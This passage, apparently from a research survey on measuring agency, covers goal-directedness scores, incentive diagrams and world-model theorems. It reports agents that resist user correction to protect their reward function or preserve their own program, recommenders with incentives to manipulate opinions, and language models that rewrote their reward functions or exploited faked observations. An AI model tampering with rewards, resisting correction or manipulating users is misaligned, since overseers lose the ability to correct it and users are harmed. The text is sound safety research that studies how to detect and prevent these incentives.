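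If the target includes the system's own actions and any utility function is allowed, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. Measuring how strongly a language model pursues goals about the text it produces therefore wouldn't be very informative. Leaving out the variable that a system's goal actually depends on can make the score misleadingly low.

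Unlike the causal test, the measure doesn't separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some intermediate variables carry all the information that the decisions provide about a target, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. This is useful in practice because a system that pursues some outcome next week should already appear goal-directed about the state of the world tomorrow, if that state carries all of the system's influence on the outcome.

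### A walk beside a cliff

When the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future, the maximum-entropy policies choose better actions more often. A single number, $\beta$, sets how strongly they favor those actions. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes almost certain. An algorithm can find the score by raising $\beta$ whenever the real system gets more utility than the maximum-entropy policy, and lowering it whenever the system gets less. If the goal is unknown, the algorithm represents the utility function with a neural network and adjusts the network along with $\beta$. The algorithm may miss the utility function that gives the highest score, so its result is only a lower bound.

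MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the goal in the top right. On 30% of moves, wind blows it an extra square up. The goal is worth 10, each cliff square −10, and every other square −1. In the first experiment, the agent acted randomly some proportion of the time and otherwise took the best action. The scores below are totals over all its decisions, in natural-logarithm units.

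| Proportion of random actions | Score for the real reward | Score for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

In the second experiment the agent always acted optimally, but the researchers made the goal easier to reach by extending it over more squares.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the real reward | Score for the best-fitting goal |
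|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say that the score for the real reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score does fall up to three goal squares, but it rises slightly at four. The score for the best-fitting goal stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching those squares predicts its path better than the real reward does. With one goal square, the best-fitting goal scores lower than the real reward, which suggests that the search did not find the best utility function.

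Scores are also much lower in the first table than in the second. An optimal agent scores at least 16.8 for the real reward, but one that acts at random a tenth of the time scores only 2.4. Random steps beside a cliff sharply reduce the reward, so the score probably drops because the model that matches the agent's reward is much more erratic than the agent itself. If so, a low score can result as much from the environment's heavy penalties for mistakes as from weak pursuit of the goal.

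### The rock again

MacDermott and colleagues see their measure as an improvement on the causal test partly because it doesn't require labeling variables as mechanisms. In their mouse example, the mouse observes which side the cheese is on, and the model represents this as an ordinary variable. The causal test finds no agent in that model, but finds one in an essentially equivalent model that represents the same facts with mechanism variables. The new measure gives the same score in both.

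But this measure is more vulnerable than the causal test to accidental success. Suppose we describe the rock in the pipe as making a "decision" between fitting and not fitting, with a utility of 1 for blocking the water. The rock always fits, so it scores the full 1 bit. If pipes came in two equally common sizes and the rock fitted only one, it would succeed half the time and score zero. The causal test avoids the problem by varying the conditions experimentally.

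MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the conditions in which the researcher observes the system. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also computing the score under interventions, but leave this to future work.

### How rare is success?

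Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asks how often a random policy would do at least as well as the system. Her measure is part of a theory that Kosoy and Appel present in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which also aims to determine which programs the physical universe is running. She wants an AI to use the measure to identify its user among those programs and infer what the user wants. *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy whose writer warns that it may misunderstand her, gives the formula in essentially this form:

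$$g(G \mid U) = -\log \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\bigl[U(\pi) \ge U(G)\bigr]$$

Here $U(G)$ is the utility of the world with the system $G$ in it, and $U(\pi)$ is the utility if a policy $\pi$ drawn at random from a distribution $\xi$ ran in place of $G$. The system's degree of agency is $g(G \mid U) - K(U)$, where $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for the goal.

Suppose a system answers ten yes-or-no questions, and the goal of answering correctly takes 3 bits to describe. If it gets all ten right, only one of the 1,024 possible sets of answers does as well, so $g$ is 10 bits, and subtracting the 3 bits gives a degree of agency of 7. If it gets eight right, 56 of the 1,024 sets do at least as well, so $g$ is about 4.2 and the degree of agency is about 1.2.

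Subtracting $K(U)$ is meant to rule out contrived goals. *PreDCA* gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being exactly the table it is, but a goal that specified the table completely would be extremely complex. Likewise, the goal of giving exactly the ten answers that the system gave would take about 10 bits to specify, which cancels the 10 bits of success.

Whether this works for long records depends on how one draws the random policies. Suppose a program 1,000 bits long answers 5,000 yes-or-no questions. The goal "answer as this program does" takes about 1,000 bits to describe. If a random policy tosses a coin for each answer, it matches the program with probability $2^{-5000}$, so the contrived goal gives a degree of agency of about 4,000 bits, and almost any program looks like an agent once it has run long enough. If random policies are instead random programs, the chance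 of drawing this one is about $2^{-1000}$, so $g$ is at most about 1,000 bits and the contrived goal gives a degree of agency of about zero at most.

An earlier version of Kosoy's measure was roughly the length of the shortest program that is as successful as the agent, minus the length of a description of the agent's goal and initial beliefs. Changing the reference machine changes this difference by at most a constant, but it can move a Legg-Hutter score from near the maximum to near the minimum.

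### Separating effort from ability in language models

All of these measures give low scores to a system that tries hard and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that this confuses goal-directedness with capability. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it by

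$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its capabilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

Suppose random choices build towers 15 cm high on average, and a model could reach 17 cm by fully using its abilities. If it reaches 16.5 cm, its score is $(16.5 - 15)/(17 - 15) = 0.75$. A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

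To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and tested those separately. All the tasks used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement of a block's height had a typical error of 10%, and the model could measure a block any number of times. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 is typically off by 0.2 cm.

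| Task | What the model had to do | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower of two | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Also build the two towers, despite occasional random actions and distracting text | The same, plus building |
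| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

For information gathering, the researchers first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the builder's towers shows how tall a tower the model could have built if it had measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task.

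Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, scoring so close to full marks on those tasks that the researchers could not be certain they fell short. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

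The scores differed from plain performance. No model planned and executed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built as well in the full task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building in isolation but no better than the others in the full task. Longer tasks also filled more of the models' context, but the researchers found that this didn't explain the drop in performance.

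The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. This consistency is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its information gathering worse. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what it could have achieved.

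The method assumes that models try harder on short subtasks than on long tasks. A model that was equally careless on both would appear less capable than it is, and could get a full score. The model also has to understand how the subtasks fit together, or a failure to plan would look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always understood this, though on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

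A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and those aims compete with careful measurement. The test measures only how strongly the model pursues the goal in the prompt, just as an experiment on a hungry animal's persistence doesn't measure its wish to save energy.

These results come from a single simple environment and may not hold for newer models. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before they answer, but these often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends the approach by changing the environment in controlled ways and adding tasks with several goals, to see whether an agent's pursuit of a goal carries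 over to these new settings. It also probes the model's internal representations, which could help when the agent's behaviour is consistent with more than one goal.

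## Predicting what an agent has reason to influence

The measures in the previous section require observing a finished system. A designer would rather know before building a system whether it will have a reason to do something harmful, such as manipulate its users. The designer can draw a causal influence diagram of the planned system and work out from the arrows alone which variables the agent might gain from knowing or controlling. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that tests of this kind work for an agent that makes a single decision and always chooses a best policy.

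### What is worth knowing

One of their examples is a system that chooses posts to show a user and wants as many clicks as possible. It can't see the user's opinions, but it has a model of them. The posts may also change those opinions. The main chain in the diagram is

$$\text{original opinions} \to \text{model} \to \text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

There are two more arrows, from the original opinions to the influenced opinions and from the posts directly to the clicks. The choice of posts is the decision, and the clicks are the utility.

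A variable has value of information if the agent could get a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. We can test for this by adding an arrow from the variable to the decision and checking whether the variable could still provide information about the utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Information can flow with or against the arrows on a path unless a variable on the path blocks it. A known variable in the middle of a chain ($X \to W \to Y$) or a fork ($X \leftarrow W \to Y$) blocks the path. A variable with two arrows on the path pointing into it ($X \to W \leftarrow Y$) blocks the path unless its value, or the value of something it affects, is known.

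The user's original opinions pass the test. They affect the influenced opinions, which affect the clicks, and the recommender observes nothing along that path. If it could observe the original opinions directly, its model of them would become useless, because every path from the model to the clicks would run through something it had already observed. The test doesn't apply to the influenced opinions because they don't exist until after the decision.

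### What is worth controlling

An agent may also benefit from controlling a variable. The recommender would get more clicks if it could set the user's original opinions, but no action of its own can change them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues therefore define a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, which covers only what the agent's decision can affect. There is such an incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision $d$,

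$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

Here $U$ is the utility the agent actually gets, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while the actual decision still had all its other effects.

Suppose calm posts leave a moderate user moderate, while angry posts make her partisan. The table gives the probability that she clicks on a post.

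| Posts | If she is moderate | If she is partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Angry | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Calm posts get a click rate of 0.3 and angry posts get 0.6, so the recommender's best policy is to show angry posts. To test whether the posts' effect on the user's opinions matters, we keep the angry posts but give her the opinions she would have had after seeing calm ones. The click rate falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

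A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility. The influenced opinions are on such a path and the original opinions aren't. When a path exists, some choice of numbers creates the incentive, but others may not. For instance, the incentive to influence opinions would vanish if partisan and moderate users clicked at the same rates. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't establish that one exists or show how strong it is.

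### Removing the path

This suggests that designers could aim to leave no path from the system's decision through a protected variable to its utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then have no effect on the utility. In the example, a model of a moderate user predicts a click rate of 0.3 for calm posts and 0.1 for angry ones, so the recommender shows calm posts. A system that passes the test may still change people's opinions as a side effect, but doing so does not increase its utility.

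*MONA* (2025) applies the same test to agents that act many times. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent may have an incentive to control every later state and reward, which can lead it to plan a trick several steps ahead. MONA instead trains the agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's approval of it. The paper proves that this agent has an incentive to control the immediate state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward.

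### Two diagrams that mislead

Anyone who uses these tests has to draw the diagram first, and Kenton and colleagues found two cases in which a reasonable-looking diagram gives the wrong answer.

The first case is the redesigned recommender. Engineers usually train a click model on records of past users, some of whom had already become partisan when they clicked. In the example, the records would show a click rate of 0.6 for angry posts, so the model would predict 0.6 and the recommender would still show angry posts. If angry posts no longer made anyone partisan, new records would show a rate of 0.1, and a retrained recommender would switch to calm posts. The recommender therefore adapts to how its posts change people, even though its utility doesn't include their changed opinions. Kenton and colleagues say that one can interpret this as influencing users in a goal-directed way.

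The diagram is correct for any single recommendation, because the predicted clicks don't depend on what the user later thinks. That dependence arises over repeated rounds of collecting data and training. It appears only in a graph with mechanism variables, which represent the rules connecting the other variables. In that graph, one arrow runs from the rule for how users change to the rule for predicted clicks, and another runs from the rule for predicted clicks to the recommender's policy.

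*Agent Incentives* had already warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, and suggested training it on posts offered individually, so the two papers largely agree about which recommenders are safe. But the warning was in the text, not the diagram, which fits both the safe recommender and the unsafe one.

The second case answers a doubt that Paul Christiano raised in 2019 about actor-critic systems. If a modeller treats the critic as the only agent, with the accuracy of its reward predictions as its utility, and treats the actor's choice as a chance variable, the predictions affect that utility only through the comparison with the actual reward. They don't affect it through the state of the world or the reward itself, so the test implies that the system has no incentive to influence either. Yet the system as a whole learns to take the best-rewarded action, so in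 any practical sense it is trying to influence both.

Drawing the actor as a second agent corrects the diagram, but the test still doesn't apply, because it was proved only for a single agent. Applying it to each agent separately would give the same wrong answer, because the actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the path from the actor's action to that prediction doesn't go through the world either. Kenton and colleagues say that influence exerted jointly by several agents needs a new concept. The coarser model described earlier, with a single agent that seeks reward, does show the incentive.

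They conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to another mechanism. Both misleading diagrams violate this condition. In the recommender, the rule for predicted clicks responds to how users change. In the single-agent diagram of the actor-critic system, the actor's rule responds to the critic's, although the diagram shows the actor's choice as a chance node.

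Kenton and colleagues think the condition is often reasonable. A designer can partly check it by asking where each component came from. A component trained on data adapts to whatever produced the data, while a physical button works the same way regardless of what its users are like. MONA's guarantee may depend on this too. If the overseer learns what to approve by watching how earlier actions turned out, later states can influence the agent through the approval.

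Researchers have begun to extend the theory beyond one agent and one decision, as Hammond and colleagues hoped their causal games would allow. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses these games to evaluate several agents' incentives and modify them to meet a specification. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an agent's intentions by its reasons for choosing its policy, and shows that intention has the same graphical criteria as the instrumental control incentive.

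*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that earlier incentive analysis assumed causal decision theory, and that agents with other decision theories face different incentives. For example, an evidential agent may cooperate with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma even though no arrow leads from one choice to the other, so looking for a path between the choices would miss its motive.

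### The delusion box

AIXI is defined as an agent that maximises expected reward, so we don't need a diagram to identify its motive. But reward reaches the agent as a signal, which a capable agent might find a way to control. Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by adding a delusion box to the environment. The box sits between the rest of the world and the agent's inputs, and it runs any program the agent gives it. At first it passes everything through unchanged.

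Suppose the agent gives probability $P$ to the existence of such a box, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per round if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. The maximum reward is 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since it delivers the maximum if it exists. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is, once} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

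A probability above 2/3 is enough if the agent otherwise expects 0.5 per round, but it needs about 0.91 if it expects 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become this confident, which an AIXI that stops exploring might never do.

The box is an ordinary part of the environment and delivers the maximum reward, so an agent that uses it is doing what its definition requires. By contrast, AIXI's choice of the red button, in the section on embedded agents, is a misjudgement.

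Ring and Orseau also consider three agents that maximize something other than reward. Their argument for each result is partly informal, and they don't present the results as theorems.

| What the agent wants | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can set the reward to 1 |
| Observations that show a goal has been reached, as soon as possible | Yes | Faking them can be quicker |
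| Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | It can make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge of its environment | Not consistently | The box's output would teach it nothing about the world behind the box |

For the second agent, each round of delay halves the value of success. If faking the observations saves three rounds, it will use the box even if the box has only a little over a 1/8 chance of existing. So replacing the reward signal with a goal doesn't solve the problem if the agent judges the goal by its observations.

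An agent with full control of its reward has nothing further to gain from the world, but it may still do harm to avoid losing that control. Ring and Orseau consider a setting in which the environment can overwrite the agent's program with a simple one that gets no reward. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own program.

### Comparing remedies

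The two traditions came together on this problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to compare remedies, most of which other researchers had already proposed. It distinguishes two kinds of tampering, changing the reward function (the program that calculates the agent's reward) and feeding that program false information, as with the delusion box. It doesn't count it as tampering when an agent merely exploits a badly chosen reward function, for instance by driving in circles to collect points.

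Their example of the first kind is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward in each round is

$$\theta_{\text{diamond}} \times \text{diamonds in the goal area} + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times \text{rocks in the goal area}$$

The user wants diamonds, so the intended values are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the values. The agent can also flip either value itself by stepping on a certain square. One diamond in the goal area earns 1 per round under the corrected function, and one rock earns 1 under the mistaken one. An agent that sets both values to 1 and delivers one of each earns 2. The diagram shows this way of increasing reward as a path from the agent's action through the later reward function to the later reward.

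The first remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007, is to have the agent evaluate future states by its current reward function. Changing the function then has no direct benefit for the agent. This design has two versions. In the first, the agent anticipates that a new reward function would change its future actions, so the diagram contains a path from its action through the later reward function to its later actions, and from there to the outcomes it cares about now. The agent therefore has a reason to protect its current function, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. In the second, the agent plans as if it will choose all future actions by its current function, even though it won't. This removes the path, and the agent neither seeks nor resists correction.

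This second version makes the same false assumption that led AIXI to press the red button. An agent that ignores the consequences of being changed may fail to avoid harmful changes, but it also has no motive to stop its user from making good ones. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

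A second group of remedies prevents the agent from influencing what counts as reward. A direct learner tries to satisfy the user's actual preferences and treats the user's actions as evidence about those preferences. A counterfactual agent uses the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy.

| Design | Possible remaining incentive | What it does in the grid |
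|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | To change its reward function | Sets both values to 1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, anticipating changes | To preserve the function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | None concerning the function | Gets corrected on its way and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner | To get better evidence of what the user wants | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
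| Counterfactual agent | To get better evidence of what the user would have chosen | Collects diamonds |

The incentive to get better evidence is usually welcome, but it could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force. A direct learner also never observes whether it has satisfied the user's real preferences, so its designers have to specify correctly how the user's behaviour reflects those preferences.

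All of these results depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. For example, the paper assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The paper also assumes that the agent optimises the objective in the diagram, which training doesn't guarantee.

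For the second kind of tampering, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 to base reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what it observes. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera, it still knows there is no diamond, so it gains nothing. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that the agent also needs an accurate model of its environment, but argues that an agent without one would have more basic problems, such as harming itself by mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

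Rewards could also depend on the entire history of actions and observations, so the designer could withhold reward from an agent that uses the box. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. But the function in their proof rewards only that policy, and anyone who could write it could program the policy directly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this kind of objective more rigorous by defining optimal policies for AIXI-like agents with a general class of utility functions over histories. The designer still has to find a utility function that fake observations can't satisfy.

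### Evidence from language models

Researchers can use language models to test whether trained systems tamper with their rewards. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that the risk is growing because developers increasingly have models evaluate their own outputs. In a diagram, self-evaluation adds a path from the model's output to its reward that goes through the model's own evaluation and bypasses the quality of the work.

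The most direct evidence of reward function tampering comes from a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in less than 1% of cases, that neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated it, and that such a training sequence may not arise naturally. The experiment shows that the behaviour is possible, but provides little evidence of how common it would be under ordinary training.

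*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of older grid environments to text. In one, an agent waters tomatoes and gets reward for those that look watered, but it can also stand on a square that makes every tomato look watered. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
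| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Çağatan and Zhao say the large gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with the models exploiting the observations. But the gaps are weak evidence of a motive, because the prompts didn't explain the task or what earned reward, and the highest possible observed reward was about 55. In another environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent score for not resisting shutdown only because it mistook the shutdown square for something to collect. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning and report that this widened the gap between observed and hidden reward. The training didn't include the tomato environment, so that result is more about exploiting flawed rewards than about controlling the signal.

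Good behaviour in training may not show how an AI will behave later, either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a trained AI with a bear cub that has learnt to behave well in return for fish. Once the bear is a strong adult, it may realise that it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. Likewise, an AI that had no opportunity to tamper with its rewards during training could come to see them as the output of a particular mechanism, and act very differently once it can seize that mechanism.

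## Inferring a world model from competent behaviour

Incentive analysis starts from a diagram of an agent's surroundings. One can also start from how well an agent performs and work out what information it must contain. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Richens, Abel and colleagues, have proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks, its policy must encode a world model, even if its designers didn't build one in. A world model here means information from which one can predict what actions will do. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) calls results of this kind "selection theorems". By contrast, Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to it, without an internal representation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the view behind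 much "model-free" reinforcement learning, in which designers don't build in a component that predicts the effects of actions.

### Betting on a warm room

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision in an environment with a causal graph. The agent is told how the environment has changed and has to choose well without practice under the new conditions. Each change is a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as fixing it, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes and no. The change may be chosen at random. Such changes make sense whichever way the arrows in the graph point, so the proof doesn't assume the structure it is meant to recover.

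The imaginary town from the first section can illustrate the proof. In that town, the weather affects the heater, and both affect whether the room is warm by morning. Suppose an agent bets on "warm" or "not warm" and gets 1 if it is right. It sees neither the weather nor the heater, but it always makes the best bet. An experimenter who sees only its bets can recover the probabilities in the town's table.

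The experimenter first announces that the heater will be on, and that with probability $q$ someone will also chill the room. The chance of a warm room is $(1-q) \times 0.80$, which falls to one half at $q = 0.375$. The agent switches its bet at that value, so the experimenter can calculate that the chance without chilling is $0.5/(1-0.375) = 0.80$. If the experimenter announces that the heater will be off, the agent switches as soon as $q$ rises above zero, so the chance of a warm room without chilling is 0.50. The difference of 0.30 is the heater's causal effect, and the association in the town's log has the opposite sign.

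The bets also reveal how the weather affects the heater, though the agent never bets on the heater. On a night that the experimenter makes cold, the switching points give a chance of a warm room of 0.60 with the heater forced on, 0.20 with it forced off, and 0.56 with the thermostat in control. (For the 0.20, the experimenter has to offer to warm the room instead of chilling it.) If $h$ is the chance that the thermostat runs the heater on a cold night, then

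$$0.60h + 0.20(1-h) = 0.56, \quad \text{so} \quad h = 0.9$$

Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, an optimal agent's choices under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility, directly or indirectly. If the agent's regret is at most some small $\delta$, the reconstructed model is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to $\delta$, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good approximate causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

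### How much the causal theorem assumes

The theorem covers only decisions that don't influence the environment variables on which the utility depends. Bets and diagnoses qualify, but most reinforcement learning tasks don't, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. The best decision must also depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise the agent could ignore them. The theorem also excludes some finely tuned environments. For example, a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average may never affect the best choice, in which case its effect can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

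The most demanding condition is that the agent must do well after every local change to every relevant variable, including variables it can't see. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to assess their risks well she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. But few doctors could cope with every possible change to human physiology. Richens and Everitt suggest that agents who handle a smaller range of changes have correspondingly less complete causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much less.

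Kenton and colleagues use the same kind of change to detect agents. Their test checks for any response of the right kind, whereas this theorem requires a good response every time. However, their guarantee that the test works also assumes optimal responses. For decisions like the bet, an agent that always responds optimally must have a complete causal model of everything that matters to its utility. A real system can therefore be an agent by their definition and still fall far short of what their guarantee assumes.

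The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Different causal graphs can produce the same log of weather, heating and warmth. If an agent is trained only on that log, and nothing else indicates the direction of the graph's arrows, no training method can reliably make it bet well after someone overrides the thermostat.

### Goals in sequence

Richens and colleagues keep the environment the same and vary the goal. The environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other. It is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far as input.

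The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, in the next step, or eventually. Other goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to make a series of repairs in the right order or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a maximum failure rate of $\delta$ up to a certain depth if its chance of achieving each goal of that depth or less is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.4.

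The proof gives a procedure for extracting a world model from such an agent. Suppose that a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, and a researcher wants to find this figure by questioning a robot that lives behind it. The researcher gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Raise the left arm, then make 100 attempts at the door, of which at most $r$ succeed.
- Raise the right arm, then make 100 attempts at the door, of which more than $r$ succeed.

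Both alternatives require the same pushes, so the robot's only useful choice is which result to aim for. Its first movement reveals that choice, so the researcher doesn't have to wait for the pushes. The table shows the chance of success for several values of $r$.

| $r$ | At most $r$ successes | More than $r$ successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.84 | Right arm |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Right arm |
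| 30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Left arm |
| 35 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Left arm |

The researcher raises $r$ until the robot switches arms. An optimal robot switches at 30, so the estimate is about $30/100 = 0.3$. (The published algorithm subtracts one half from $r$ first, which gives 0.295.) A robot with a failure rate of up to 0.2 may choose wrongly when the alternatives are nearly equal, but here it must still switch at 29, 30 or 31. The researcher recovers the rules of the whole environment by repeating this for every state, action and outcome. The procedure takes the robot's goals as known, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers them.

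### How accurate the model must be

A goal with $n$ attempts has a depth of $2n+1$. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $\hat p$, then

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, this gives the following maximum errors.

| Attempts | Depth of goal | Maximum error if $\delta = 0.1$ | Maximum error if $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
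| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 20,001 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

Even a robot guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode the probability accurately if the guarantee covers long enough goals. The error shrinks faster for nearly optimal agents, roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Rare events are an exception. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the error bound for an optimal robot and 100 attempts would be about 0.003, three times the probability, so the robot could treat the door as permanently stuck.

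The result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose a robot has to get through one of two doors on its next move, and one door opens on 30% of pushes and the other on 20%. The robot only needs to know which door opens more often, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind places no limits on any single probability. For example, if all actions had the same effects, every policy would be optimal for immediate goals, whatever those effects were.

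The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with one fixed goal, however far ahead it has to look. AlphaGo's policy network isn't given different goals or information about rule changes, so neither theorem shows that it contains a model of go.

The two theorems also differ in the kind of knowledge an agent needs. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and a fan at the same moment. To achieve any goal involving them, an agent needs to know only that the button turns on both. If someone cuts the wire to the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the fan gets its power through the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

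### Recovering a model from a program

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each length of record, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for each maximum goal depth.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
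|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because at every depth each one failed completely at some goals. The procedure still worked, so a low average failure rate was enough in practice.

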